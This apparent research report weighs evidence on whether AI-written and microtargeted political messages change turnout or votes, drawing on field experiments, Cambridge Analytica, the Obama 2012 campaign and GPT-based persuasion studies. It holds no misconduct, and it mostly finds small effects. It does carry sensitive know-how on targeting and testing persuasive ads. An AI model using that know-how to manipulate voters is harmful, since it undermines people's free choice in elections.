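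If the difference is real, it gained Biden very few votes. A voter with a Trump support score of 35 has roughly a 65% chance of preferring Biden, so getting a hundred more such people to vote adds about 65 votes for Biden and 35 for Trump, a net gain of 30. A 0.4 pp increase in turnout would therefore add about 0.12 net votes per hundred people targeted. Acronym spent $4.46 per voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, so each net vote gained through turnout cost around $3,700. The ads may also have changed some people's choice of candidate, which can't be measured from voting records.

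The other experiment, reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed ads instead of adding them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users before the 2020 election. Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political ads in some participants' feeds with other ads for the last six weeks of the campaign. A second group on Facebook lost only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as uploaded lists of names. Users in the Facebook control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week.

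Removing the ads had no statistically significant effect on turnout, opinions of Trump, political knowledge, polarization or donations, once the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The intervals excluded effects on self-reported turnout larger than about 0.7 pp. The interval for votes was wider. Facebook users who saw the ads gave their own party's presidential candidate an estimated 2.0 more net votes per hundred people than users who didn't, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A voter who switches sides changes the net vote by two, so the estimate corresponds to a 1 pp shift in vote share, and the top of the interval to about 2 pp.

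Any effect of the Facebook ads on votes in this experiment was too small for even this sample to measure, but it could still matter a great deal in a close state. Allcott and colleagues can't rule out a return of 30 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, compared with about six in an estimate they cite for television.

The group most relevant to microtargeting lost only the list-targeted ads. Its members were more likely to vote for Trump, by 0.027 on a scale from −1 (Biden) to 1 (Trump). The researchers think this was probably chance, although it would be consistent with targeted ads having helped Biden, since most presidential ads on Facebook favored the Democrats. The result was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests, removing every political ad had no such effect, and the change came mostly from people who would have seen few political ads anyway. The group's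 opinions of Trump also didn't change.

In a smaller trial during a 2018 race for the US House in Florida, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned precincts to receive Facebook and Instagram ads for the Democrat. They found a small effect on vote share, with what they considered reasonable precision. When Allcott and colleagues converted the result into votes per 1,000 ad impressions, the estimate was −0.4 with a standard error of 8. The ads clearly didn't transform the election, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether ads like these are worth buying.

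### Turnout as the easier target

Getting supporters to vote is a different task from changing minds, and researchers have studied it for much longer. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* traces the earliest field studies to the political scientist Harold Gosnell in the 1920s.

Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, reanalyzed 240 American experiments to compare general elections for Congress and the presidency with all other elections. Every method they could compare raised turnout less in these prominent elections, by 33% to 76%. The people who still aren't voting in them are harder to mobilize, and more groups are already contacting them. Fortier-Chouinard, Bodet and colleagues (2022), in *Getting the Message Out*, similarly found that mail raises turnout more in primaries.

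The next table gives the effects on turnout in prominent elections, in percentage points. For canvassing and phone calls, the last column is the effect on a person reached multiplied by the share of people campaigns typically reach.

| Method | Effect on a person reached | Share reached | Effect per person on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing | 3.05 | 25–30% | 0.8–0.9 |
| Calls from volunteers | 2.28 | 10–12% | 0.2–0.3 |
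| Calls from paid staff | 0.74 | 6% | 0.04 |
| Ordinary mail | | | 0.28 |
| Mail using social pressure | | | 1.38 |
| Texts from an unfamiliar sender | | | 0.22 |

Social pressure mail typically reminds people that others can find out whether they voted. The estimate of its effect rests on only five experiments, and the estimate for texts rests on four. Turnout may be even harder to raise in presidential elections. Only 40 of the 240 experiments were in presidential years, and in those years ordinary mail raised turnout by 0.05 pp on average, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.33. Online ads haven't done better. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration*, a 2023 paper on three randomized trials, reports no effect on registration, even though the ads reached many people and got plenty of clicks and reactions.

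Kalla and Broockman conclude that campaigns may spend too little on turnout. They argue that Working America's canvassers in North Carolina would probably have won fewer net votes if they had been persuading people instead of mobilizing supporters. The figures above support this for canvassing. A canvasser who reaches 100 people, 90 of whom favor her candidate, raises their turnout by about 3 pp, for a net gain of about 2.4 votes. At Kalla and Broockman's estimated effect of 0.58 pp, personal persuasion would gain about 1.2 net votes per 100 people if all of them voted.

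The comparison is much closer for mail. Ordinary turnout mail to the same hundred people would gain about 0.2 net votes. Kalla and Broockman's estimate for persuasion by mail, ads and other impersonal contact is 0.28 percentage points, or about 0.6 net votes, but its interval runs from −0.27 to 0.83 points. A campaign can be fairly confident of a tiny gain from mailing its supporters a reminder, while trying to persuade voters may gain it more or nothing.

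Campaigns' data is also useful for mobilization, because the net votes a drive gains depend on whom it reaches. If a drive raises turnout by 1 pp among people who favor Ortiz by 65 to 35, she gains 0.3 net votes per hundred people. If they favor her by 80 to 20, she gains 0.6. A model that predicted support that much better would double the net votes gained from the same reminder. In 2020, presidential campaigns already used Facebook more to reach their own side than to convert the other. Allcott and colleagues found that strong partisans saw the most presidential ads and independents the fewest, and that 46% of these ads asked for donations while 26% tried to persuade.

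### What the null results leave open

A small average effect can decide a close race, and the skeptics' evidence doesn't rule this out. Coppock himself says in Yale's press release *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects like those he measured could make the difference between winning and losing. If Ortiz contacted the 9,000 likely persuadable voters on her list, an average effect of 0.13 pp would gain her about 12 votes. An effect at the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval would gain her about 50, which would change her margin by about 100. State legislative elections are sometimes that close, but not often. These estimates are for the whole effect of a contact, and AI's uplift would be only a fraction of that.

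The objection that single contacts aren't campaigns is stronger. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up, and suggest that parties test this by randomizing whole strategies between districts. If ten contacts each had an effect of 0.13 pp, the total would be 1.3 pp. Later contacts would probably have smaller effects, since Mann and Haenschen note that repeated turnout messages bring diminishing returns. The two large digital experiments only partly answer the objection. Acronym's measured turnout but not vote choice, and the Facebook and Instagram experiment's estimate for vote choice was too imprecise to settle the question. Both took place in a presidential election, where voters had already heard a lot about the candidates.

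Nearly all of this evidence is American, and there is reason to expect larger effects in countries where fewer people are attached to a party. Allcott and colleagues' comparison table includes two foreign trials of online ads. Ads for a party in Berlin's 2016 election gained about 0.9 votes per 1,000 impressions. Ads about incumbents' performance in Mexican local elections in 2018 gained about 23, far more than any American trial in the table, but with a standard error of 14. *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe* reports considerable uncertainty about canvassing's effects on European turnout and finds that different turnout rates don't explain why these effects differ from American ones.

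People wrote every message in these trials. Even the Facebook and Instagram experiment, accepted for publication in September 2025, studied ads from 2020. The trials therefore don't measure how AI-written messages would perform, but they do show the obstacles such messages would face. More persuasive writing would overcome only some of these, since better arguments don't stop people from forgetting or make them open the door. Better arguments might help where voters lack information, so AI is most likely to move votes in primaries, ballot measures and races with little-known candidates. Those campaigns also tend to have less money, so a cheap substitute for a professional writer could make more difference to them than to a presidential campaign that already employs dozens.

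## What past data-driven campaigns gained from targeting and testing

Field experiments find small average effects, but a campaign might still do better by using data to decide whom to contact and what to say. Several campaigns are famous for using data this way, but mostly because they held a lot of it or because they won. There is much less evidence from comparing a campaign that used data with a similar one that didn't.

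### Cambridge Analytica

SCL Elections, a British consultancy, did most of its work under the brand Cambridge Analytica. Its best-known data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University who built a Facebook quiz app that estimated people's personalities. About 300,000 people used the app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends too, and it later estimated that Kogan's app had gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's firm sold the results to SCL, which eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters.

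The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, seized SCL's computers and reported its conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. SCL had advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. A 2015 inventory listed about 50 data points per person from voter files and about 500 per person from consumer data firms, each covering 160 million people, and another 3,000 per person for 100 million people. The personality profiles contained 10 data points per person and covered 30 million people. Most of what the company knew about Americans was therefore information any campaign could buy.

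SCL's methods were ordinary too. Its analysts downloaded free software, tried several standard models on each dataset and kept the most accurate one. The ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. It also thought the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. It found internal messages in which staff doubted the results and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

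The ICO could not determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, though it suspected that the data was used in the 2016 presidential election. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) correctly complained that newspapers had misreported the ICO's letter, which was limited in scope, as clearing the company of wrongdoing. The letter also doesn't show that the company changed how people voted, because the ICO was investigating how SCL handled personal data. Nobody ran a randomized test of SCL's political ads.

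A current AI model could probably predict personality more accurately than SCL's models did, and it could write an ad for each profile, which SCL's software could not. It would still need personal data to base its predictions on. In 2014 Facebook began restricting the data apps could collect about users' friends, and Kogan's app kept its access only for a grace period, so a campaign that wanted the same data today would have to find another source.

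### The Obama campaign of 2012

Barack Obama's re-election campaign has a better claim to have used data well. The journalist Sasha Issenberg reported soon after the election that its analysts scored voters in the battleground states on how likely they were to support Obama and to vote, and updated the scores with survey calls. They also ran experiments that randomly assigned which voters heard from the campaign, then used follow-up surveys to predict which other voters would respond. To buy television time, they combined voter lists with household viewing records to find cheap programs with many persuadable viewers.

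None of this shows how many votes the data won, because there is no Obama campaign without it to compare. The political scientists Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler later estimated the two presidential campaigns' combined effect on turnout by comparing people in the same television markets who lived on opposite sides of a state border. They concluded that the campaigns had raised turnout in the most heavily targeted states by 7 to 8 percentage points, far more than any single contact achieves. This supports the objection that tests of one leaflet miss the effect of a whole campaign. But Enos and Fowler attributed most of the increase to traditional ground campaigning, and their method can't separate the effect of good data from that of a very large number of volunteers.

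The clearest gains were in fundraising. The campaign sent competing versions of an email to small groups of subscribers, then sent the winner to everyone else. Bloomberg Businessweek reported one test in which the best version was on course to raise about six times as much as the worst. The staff admitted they were bad at guessing which version would win.

Testing different versions of a message works well for fundraising because campaigns can count the donations within hours. A campaign that uses AI to write fifty versions of an email can quickly learn which one brings in the most money, so AI may well help campaigns raise more. The campaign gets no comparable signal about which version changed someone's vote, because people vote only once, on election day, and by secret ballot.

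### Personality-matched ads on Facebook

The strongest evidence for Cambridge Analytica's general idea comes from advertising for consumer products. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook doesn't let advertisers target users by personality, but it did let them target people who had "liked" particular pages. The researchers used a database of people's likes and personality test scores to pick the likes that best indicated each trait. Liking "Stargate", for example, suggested introversion.

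One campaign advertised a beauty retailer to women, with some ads designed for introverts and others for extraverts. Another advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, which is roughly a taste for novelty over convention. Each audience saw both kinds of ad. Women who saw the ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw the mismatched ad, and people who saw the matching crossword ad were 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

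These ratios compare a matched ad with a mismatched one. The paper's counts also make it possible to compare matching with the best single message. The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached.

| Product | Audience | Matched ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| | Extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app | Low openness | 956 | 415 |
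| | High openness | 478 | 537 |

If the beauty retailer's two audiences are the same size, showing each one its matching ad gives an average of 15.1 purchases per 100,000. Showing everyone the introvert ad gives 13.6, because extraverts responded to it fairly well. The gain from tailoring is about 11%, not 54%, and with only 390 purchases in the whole campaign, it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. For the crossword app, tailoring gains nothing. The ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so the company should have shown it to everyone.

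The third campaign, for a puzzle game, compared the company's usual ad with one written for its mostly introverted audience. The new ad brought in 15% more installs per person reached. Everyone in that audience was supposed to get the same new ad, so the campaign tested a better message for one group, not the matching of different messages to different people. Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that the new ad's general appeal doesn't explain the whole difference.

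In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson made the more basic objection that the studies weren't randomized experiments. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members of it see each ad, based partly on how likely they are to respond. The introverts who saw the introvert ad may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the extravert ad. If so, some of the difference in sales could come from who saw the ads rather than what the ads said.

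Matz and her co-authors replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their argument is reasonable because each beauty ad did better with its intended audience, whether introverts or extraverts. Software that just found keener shoppers for one of the ads would have raised that ad's sales in both groups. The original paper also reports that the result held after adjusting for age.

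But the software could have shown an ad to people who were more likely to buy in one audience and not in the other. If a matched ad attracted a few more early responses, for instance, the software would have had more data to learn from and might have become better at finding buyers for it. Facebook did deliver the ads unevenly. In the low-openness audience, it showed the matched crossword ad to 18,210 people and the mismatched one to 8,926.

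Later work on advertising platforms supports the general point made by Eckles and his co-authors. Braun and Schwartz (2024) studied the tools that platforms such as Meta and Google offer for comparing two ads, and documented the problem, which they call divergent delivery, in a real test. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of their work, advises advertisers to keep using these tools if they only want to know which ad will perform best on the same platform with the same settings. The tools are misleading for learning why an ad won, or whether it would win by mail or on television.

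The platform's software already uses machine learning to pick out the members of an audience who are most likely to respond, and every campaign that buys ads gets this service. A campaign's own AI would improve on this targeting only if it did this better than the platform's software.

### Field trials of targeted political messages

In *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout*, Haenschen (2022) avoided the problem of uneven delivery by randomly assigning voters to groups before Facebook was involved. Working with Progress Texas, a progressive non-profit, she took 871,479 registered voters under about 40 who seemed unlikely to vote in the 2018 midterms. She assigned 40,000 of them to each of four sets of ads, on abortion rights, healthcare, immigration and gun control, and the rest to a control group. The ads ran for seven weeks. Facebook showed a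 typical ad to only about 35% of the people assigned to it, but Haenschen compared everyone assigned to the ads with everyone in the control group, so Facebook's choice of who saw them didn't bias the comparison.

Overall, the ads changed turnout by −0.04 percentage points (pp), which is indistinguishable from zero. The abortion ads raised it by 0.49 pp, just short of statistical significance. In the four competitive congressional districts, the abortion ads raised turnout by 1.66 pp, and this result remained significant after Haenschen corrected for the number of comparisons. The other three sets of ads had no detectable effect in competitive or uncompetitive districts.

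An effect of 1.66 percentage points from online ads is surprisingly large. If the ads affected only the 35% of people who saw them, the effect on that group was nearly 5 points, as large as that of a good canvassing program. The estimate comes from about 6,200 people and is the best of several results, so another trial would probably find a smaller effect. The estimates were 1.86 points for women and 1.42 points for everyone else, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so Haenschen's claim that the effect was concentrated among women seems too strong.

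Even if the result is right, it favors selecting the best ads over tailoring ads to different groups. The abortion ads were the best of the four sets overall, and nothing in the trial suggests that another set would have worked better for some identifiable group. Progress Texas would have done best to run only the abortion ads and spend the money in competitive districts, which it could have identified from newspaper coverage. But it didn't know in advance which issue would work, which Haenschen calls the main challenge for advertisers.

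Dobber (2020), in *Data & Democracy*, tested messages that matched each voter's concerns. Before the 2018 municipal election in Utrecht, the Netherlands, he and his assistants went door to door and asked people how important six local issues were to them. A few days before the vote, each person in the treatment group received a card in the style of the Dutch Labour Party about the issue they had rated highest. The control group received nothing.

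The cards raised people's stated likelihood of voting Labour by 1.06 points on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 1.87. People who were sent a card did not vote Labour at a higher rate (seven of 51) than the control group (six of 35), but with so few people and 16 parties on the ballot, the trial could not have detected a realistic effect on votes. It also can't show that matching helped, because no group received a card on an issue chosen at random, and any friendly card from Labour might have done as well.

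The trial is more informative about the practical difficulties. Dobber wrote to 1,550 people to get 124 interviews, and 86 of those interviewed answered the second survey. He also planned to send matched ads through Facebook but failed to buy them in its auction. Only 29% of the people sent a card remembered seeing it. An AI system could have written the six cards in seconds, but the harder tasks were recruiting participants and reaching them with the messages.

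Other studies look at voters who disagree with their own party on some issue, since they should be the easiest for an opponent to win over. *Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* (Endres, 2020) examined what happens when campaigns rely on predictions of voters' policy positions. According to Dobber, Democrats who received Republican messages on an issue where they agreed with the Republican candidate became more likely to support him and less likely to support their own candidate.

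A randomized study had less encouraging results. In *Cross-Pressure and Voting Behavior*, Endres and Panagopoulos sent voters neutral information about the candidates' positions before Kentucky's 2015 election for governor. Partisans who disagreed with their own nominee about Kynect, the state's health insurance exchange, became more likely to say they would defect, but few seem to have done so on election day. Voting records suggest that people at odds with their party were instead somewhat more likely to stay home. A voter who stays home helps the other side half as much as one who switches.

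### What campaigns know about voters

Dobber and his assistants asked people what they cared about, but campaigns usually have to guess. The political scientist Eitan Hersh argued in his 2015 book *Hacking the Electorate* that campaigns learn about voters mainly from public records, and that consumer data adds much less than the industry suggests. A campaign has a good idea of who its supporters are in states where voters register with a party, but in states without party registration, such as Texas, it relies on predictions that are often wrong.

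Even basic records go out of date. When Haenschen checked her list against a voter file from after the election, she had to drop about 9% of the people on it. Most had moved to another county. Others had left the rolls, or the data company had matched them to a different person. Traits that companies infer are even less reliable, as in the commercial files that had the wrong party, or none, for a third of people.

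These errors matter more if a message can offend people who receive it by mistake. Hersh and Brian Schaffner tested this in 2013 with survey experiments in which candidates promised to stand up for a particular group. Members of the group didn't reliably prefer this to a general message, and people outside it rated the candidate lower, by enough to cancel any gain.

Suppose Ortiz has a general leaflet that raises her support by 2 pp among everyone who reads it. She also has two leaflets that each appeal to one kind of voter. They raise support by 3 pp when they reach the right person and lower it by 2 pp when they reach the wrong one. If her data put a share *q* of voters in the right group, the average effect of the special leaflets is:

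3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2

The tailored leaflets do better than the general one, which gains 2 pp, only if accuracy (*q*) is above 80%. At 67% accuracy they gain 1.35 pp, so the general leaflet is the better choice. If an AI model raised accuracy to 85%, the tailored leaflets would gain 2.25 pp, only 0.25 pp more per reader than the general one.

AI could plausibly improve these guesses when the data contain the relevant information. It can't infer a trait that the data don't reflect, and many voters have no firm view on an issue to infer. Asking people directly avoids this problem, which is one reason to be interested in chatbots, but it works only with people willing to answer.

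### Finding responsive voters by experiment

Most campaign scores predict how someone will vote, but a campaign that wants to persuade needs to know how that person will respond to a message. Someone with an even chance of voting for either party, for example, may be torn between them or may have made a firm choice that the data don't reveal. Sister District's *Holding Anti-Abortion Legislators to Account*, which reports a 2022 trial of postcards about abortion, found that the effect on turnout didn't depend on voters' predicted turnout or predicted support for the issue. The postcards had no statistically significant effect overall, so the trial was unlikely to detect differences between groups of voters, but it gives no reason to think that the scores picked out the most responsive ones.

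Ordinary scores work better when the campaign only needs to know which side someone is on. *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* reports a trial with 83,800 voters in New Hampshire, where people who haven't declared a party can vote in either primary. A political action committee used a model to find undeclared voters who would probably support Democrats in November, and urged them to vote in the Republican primary against the candidate they feared. The appeal increased their turnout. The plan depended on the model because registration records could not have identified these voters.

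To find persuadable voters, Working America ran small randomized experiments early in the 2016 campaign, looked for the kinds of people whose support had moved, and then sent its canvassers to similar people. Kalla and Broockman, in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, estimate that compared with choosing people based on polls, experience and intuition, this gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state and 9.3 in a US Senate race in another. Follow-up experiments found that the same groups were still persuadable close to election day.

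This is the closest the field evidence comes to measuring the value of better selection, because it compares the results with what the campaign would otherwise have done. The effects are large for general elections, but they need some discounting. Canvassers usually reach 25–30% of the people on their list, so 5.6 votes per 100 conversations is about 1.5 votes per 100 people listed. Working America found such groups in only some of its races, and when an analyst picks the most responsive of many groups, luck will make that group look more responsive than it is. Follow-up experiments reduce that problem, but Kalla and Broockman's warning about chance still applies.

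A lack of data on how people respond, rather than the modeling, now limits how much AI could improve targeting. In his survey experiment, Jacobs-Harukawa matched ads to people with a standard algorithm from a free software library, which he trained in under an hour. But a campaign can get response data only by contacting some voters at random, leaving others alone and surveying both groups. Detecting how an effect differs between types of voters also takes many more people than detecting the average effect. If a campaign splits its sample into two equal halves, the estimated difference in effect between them has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so measuring it equally well takes four times as many people.

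AI would help more if it made these experiments cheaper. A campaign could run a much larger randomized test with a chatbot that texts voters than with a team of canvassers, if people replied and answered the follow-up survey. AI could also combine results from many past campaigns to make a better first guess about who will respond. That would favor parties and consultancies with large archives of these results over a new candidate like Ortiz.

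### Testing ads before buying them

A campaign can also use experiments to choose its message, which requires no data on individual voters. The archive of tests from 51 campaigns that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed shows how useful this is. It contains every test the campaigns ran on one platform, so selective reporting distorts it less than usual. The differences in persuasiveness between ads were small but large enough to matter. Common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were of limited help in predicting which ads would do best, and what worked in one setting often didn't work in another.

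Campaign professionals who were asked to predict which messages would work did no better than the public. Even those who considered themselves experts did barely better than chance. A campaign that picks its ads by instinct therefore gets a roughly average ad, and it can find a better one by testing.

How much better depends on how many ads it tests and how precisely. If the true effects of possible ads follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ad that wins the test will beat the average ad by about:

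gain = σ × *m* × √*r*

Here *m* is how many standard deviations the best ad typically lies above the average, which is 1.54 for 10 ads and 2.51 for 100, and *r* is the share of the variation in test results that comes from real differences between the ads rather than chance.

Suppose Ortiz's possible ads raise support by 1 pp on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp. She tests 10 of them on 625 people each, which is close to the average group size in the archive if each experiment had one control group. She also asks people about their politics beforehand, which removes three-quarters of the chance variation in their answers. Each ad's result has a standard error of 1 pp, so *r* is 0.2 and the gain is 0.34 pp. Her chosen ad will probably raise support by about 1.34 pp, a third more than an average ad. These figures apply to people who watch the ad in a survey, and the gain in a real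 campaign would be smaller.

The next table shows the expected gain, in percentage points, for different numbers of ads and respondents.

| Total respondents | 10 ads | 100 ads |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 62,500 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.77 | 1.25 |

With AI, writing 100 ads instead of 10 adds almost no cost. But if Ortiz can afford only 6,250 survey respondents, spreading them over 100 ads would lead to a worse choice than testing 10, because each result would be so noisy that the top ad would win mostly by luck. The extra ads are valuable only if she can also test them well. She could stretch her budget by dropping weak ads early and giving the remaining respondents to the stronger ones, but the number of people willing to take surveys would still limit her testing.

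Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments can increase the influence of money in elections. A campaign that can afford to reach more people gains more votes from the same test. At $2 per respondent, Ortiz's small test would cost $12,500. If all 9,000 people on her list saw the winning ad and it kept its full advantage, she would gain about 31 votes. A national campaign that reached nine million people with its own winning ad would gain about 31,000 votes from a test at the same price.

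If AI could predict which ads will do best, campaigns would need few or no respondents to test them. Prediction is also where AI would have the most room to improve on current practice, because professionals do it so badly. A model trained on a large archive of past tests might be able to do it, but it would have to predict accurately for new ads in new races, where the usual theories have done poorly. It would only have to predict the average response to each ad, which is considerably easier than predicting each individual's response, as tailoring requires.

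## Whether a tailored message beats the best single message

Tailoring is worthwhile only if it persuades people more than the best single message a campaign could send to everyone. Published estimates of the gain range from nothing to about 70%, and in one experiment tailored messages did worse than generic ones on two of four issues. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the tailored message with, and whether they measure people's ratings of the message or their opinions on the issue.

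The apparent gain from tailoring depends heavily on what the tailored messages are compared with. Suppose again that half the people on Ortiz's list are parents, that the schools leaflet raises support by 3 pp among parents and 1 pp among the others, and that the tax leaflet has no effect on parents but raises support by 2 pp among the others. If everyone gets the leaflet that works better for their group, support rises by 2.5 pp on average. The table shows how large the gain from tailoring would appear, in percentage points, under four different comparisons.

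| Tailored mailing compared with | Effect of the alternative | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| No leaflet | 0 | 2.5 |
| The wrong leaflet for each voter | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A leaflet chosen at random | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The best single leaflet | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Only the last comparison shows what Ortiz would lose by mailing everyone the same leaflet. Many experiments instead compare tailored messages with a generic one, written for everybody but not tested against alternatives. A weak generic message makes tailoring look more useful than it is. If the generic message is better than both of Ortiz's leaflets, she should send it to everyone.

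Comparing tailored messages with no persuasive message is the least informative way to test tailoring. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, participants gave their age, gender, education and political orientation, then read texts on ten political topics. Every persuasive text was personalized, and the control group read neutral texts. This design is reasonable for comparing differently trained models, which was the study's purpose. But it can't show what the personal data added, because any effect would combine the persuasiveness of the argument with the benefit of tailoring it.

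### Matched and mismatched messages

Psychologists often compare a message that suits the reader with one that suits someone else. Matz and colleagues did this in most of their seven experiments. In the first, 120 people saw pairs of iPhone ads written by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. One pair, for example, had an ad for an enthusiastic extravert and an ad for someone quiet and reserved. People marked on a scale which ad they found more effective. Those who were one standard deviation more extraverted leaned toward the extravert ad by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

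On a scale like this, a higher score for one ad means an equally lower score for the other. Tailoring requires that different people prefer different ads, and the result shows that they do, but an ad written for everyone might have beaten both.

The political experiments used speeches in favor of climate action, each built on a different moral value. People who cared most about fairness, loyalty or authority preferred the speech that appealed to that value. Caring about purity or compassion made no clear difference. In a later experiment, participants said how much they would donate, up to $100, to the politician giving each speech. For each standard deviation more liberal they were, participants said they would donate about $2 more to a politician who used liberal arguments instead of conservative ones.

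In Matz and colleagues' strictest test, each of 320 people saw only one of two speeches, so nobody could compare them. People still rated the speech that matched their politics as more effective. The effect of matching on promised donations was about a third as large as its effect on ratings and was not statistically significant. The interval for donations was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on ratings, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect on behavior, but the evidence for ratings is firmer than the evidence for anything else. Only the last of the seven experiments compared personalized ads with generic ones, and its ads were for sneakers and a weekend in Rome.

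### How 2,490 people became persuaded

Simchon and colleagues also ran two studies in Britain, with 440 and 804 participants, in which people rated ten real political ads from Facebook and took a test of openness. A language model had already scored each ad for how much it would appeal to open people. For each extra standard deviation between a person's score and an ad's score, the ad's rating fell by 0.07 points in the first study and 0.08 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 5.

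Two further studies, with about 800 people each, used ads that AI had rewritten for people high or low in openness. The matching effect was 0.01 points for GPT-3's ads, just short of statistical significance, and 0.03 for ChatGPT's. Both effects were less than half the size of the matching effect among existing ads.

A simulation of 100,000 responses was meant to show that small effects could matter. In it, 2,490 more people rated an ad above 3, the midpoint of the scale, when the ad matched them perfectly than when the match was off by the median amount. The difference between the worst possible match and the best was 11,405 people.

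If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the median mismatch is about one standard deviation, so a perfect match would raise each person's rating by less than a tenth of a point. The 2,490 people are those who were already just below the midpoint. A voter who moves from 2.97 to 3.04 counts as persuaded, and one who moves from 2.50 to 2.57 doesn't, even though the ad affected both equally.

The total therefore depends on an arbitrary cutoff. If ratings follow a bell curve centered on 3 with a standard deviation of 1 point, moving the cutoff to 4 would reduce the number of people counted as persuaded by about 40%, without changing anyone's response to the ads. On the same assumptions, matching real ads to people would move about 2,700 to 3,000 people over the midpoint, while matching ChatGPT's ads would move about 1,100. The published figure seems to describe matching among existing ads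 better than the automated system the paper warns about.

The 1,100 figure refers to ratings, so it is less worrying than the same number of votes would be. It also comes from a comparison with an ad that fits the reader moderately badly, so a campaign that already sends everyone its best ad would gain less.

In three more studies by Carrella and colleagues, people again rated targeted ads as more persuasive than non-targeted ones. Warning people that an ad was targeted at them made no meaningful difference. Matz and colleagues similarly found that the effect largely persisted when they told participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. Disclosure rules therefore probably wouldn't remove people's preference for matching messages, but these studies can't show whether that preference changes opinions.

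### The cost of a wrong guess

An experiment that includes matched, mismatched and generic messages can separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used this design with charity appeals. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short social media posts, either for everyone or for one of 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six posts and could share a 10-cent bonus among the charities.

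In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts written for the wrong kind of person raised less money than generic posts, and posts written for the right kind raised no more. Without the generic posts for comparison, tailoring would have appeared to work, even though all of the detectable difference came from the harm of a bad match.

The second experiment, with 642 people, did find a gain. Personalized posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment but replaced the academically trained writers with ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. The change of writers may explain the gain, but the researchers found no clear difference in how much personalization helped human and AI posts, so the gain may also be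 due to chance.

Ratings did not reflect this gain in real donations. Participants rated GPT-4.5's personalized posts 4.93 out of 7 and its generic posts 4.94. Ratings can therefore overstate or understate the effect of personalization on donations. In Matz and colleagues' strictest test, personalization changed ratings more than it changed promised donations, while here it changed ratings less than it changed real donations.

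Caffier and colleagues asked participants for their traits directly. A real campaign would rely on a voter file, so it would send more people a poorly matched message.

### Tailored and generic messages from GPT-4

Hackenburg and Margetts tested all three kinds of message in a political experiment with 8,587 participants, and measured opinions instead of ratings. Some participants read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written using between one and nine of their traits. Others read a message written for someone with different traits, or one that GPT-4 had written without any personal data. Hackenburg and Margetts call this last one the "best message", but it was generic and hadn't been chosen through a large test. The table shows the change in support compared with the control group, in percentage points.

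| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages did 1.37 percentage points worse than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points, so the experiment is good evidence against a gain from tailoring of more than about a point. Tailored messages were also not clearly better than wrongly tailored ones (p = 0.15). Only the difference between generic and wrongly tailored messages was statistically significant (p = 0.016).

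For the messages about NATO, whether tailoring appears to work depends on the comparison. Correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 points, a clear success by the standard most psychological studies use, but they did 2.8 points worse than the generic message. Ortiz would care about the second result, because she could have sent the generic message to everyone.

On digital privacy, tailored messages did slightly better than the generic one. But messages written for the wrong traits did equally well, so matching messages to people's traits can't explain the difference.

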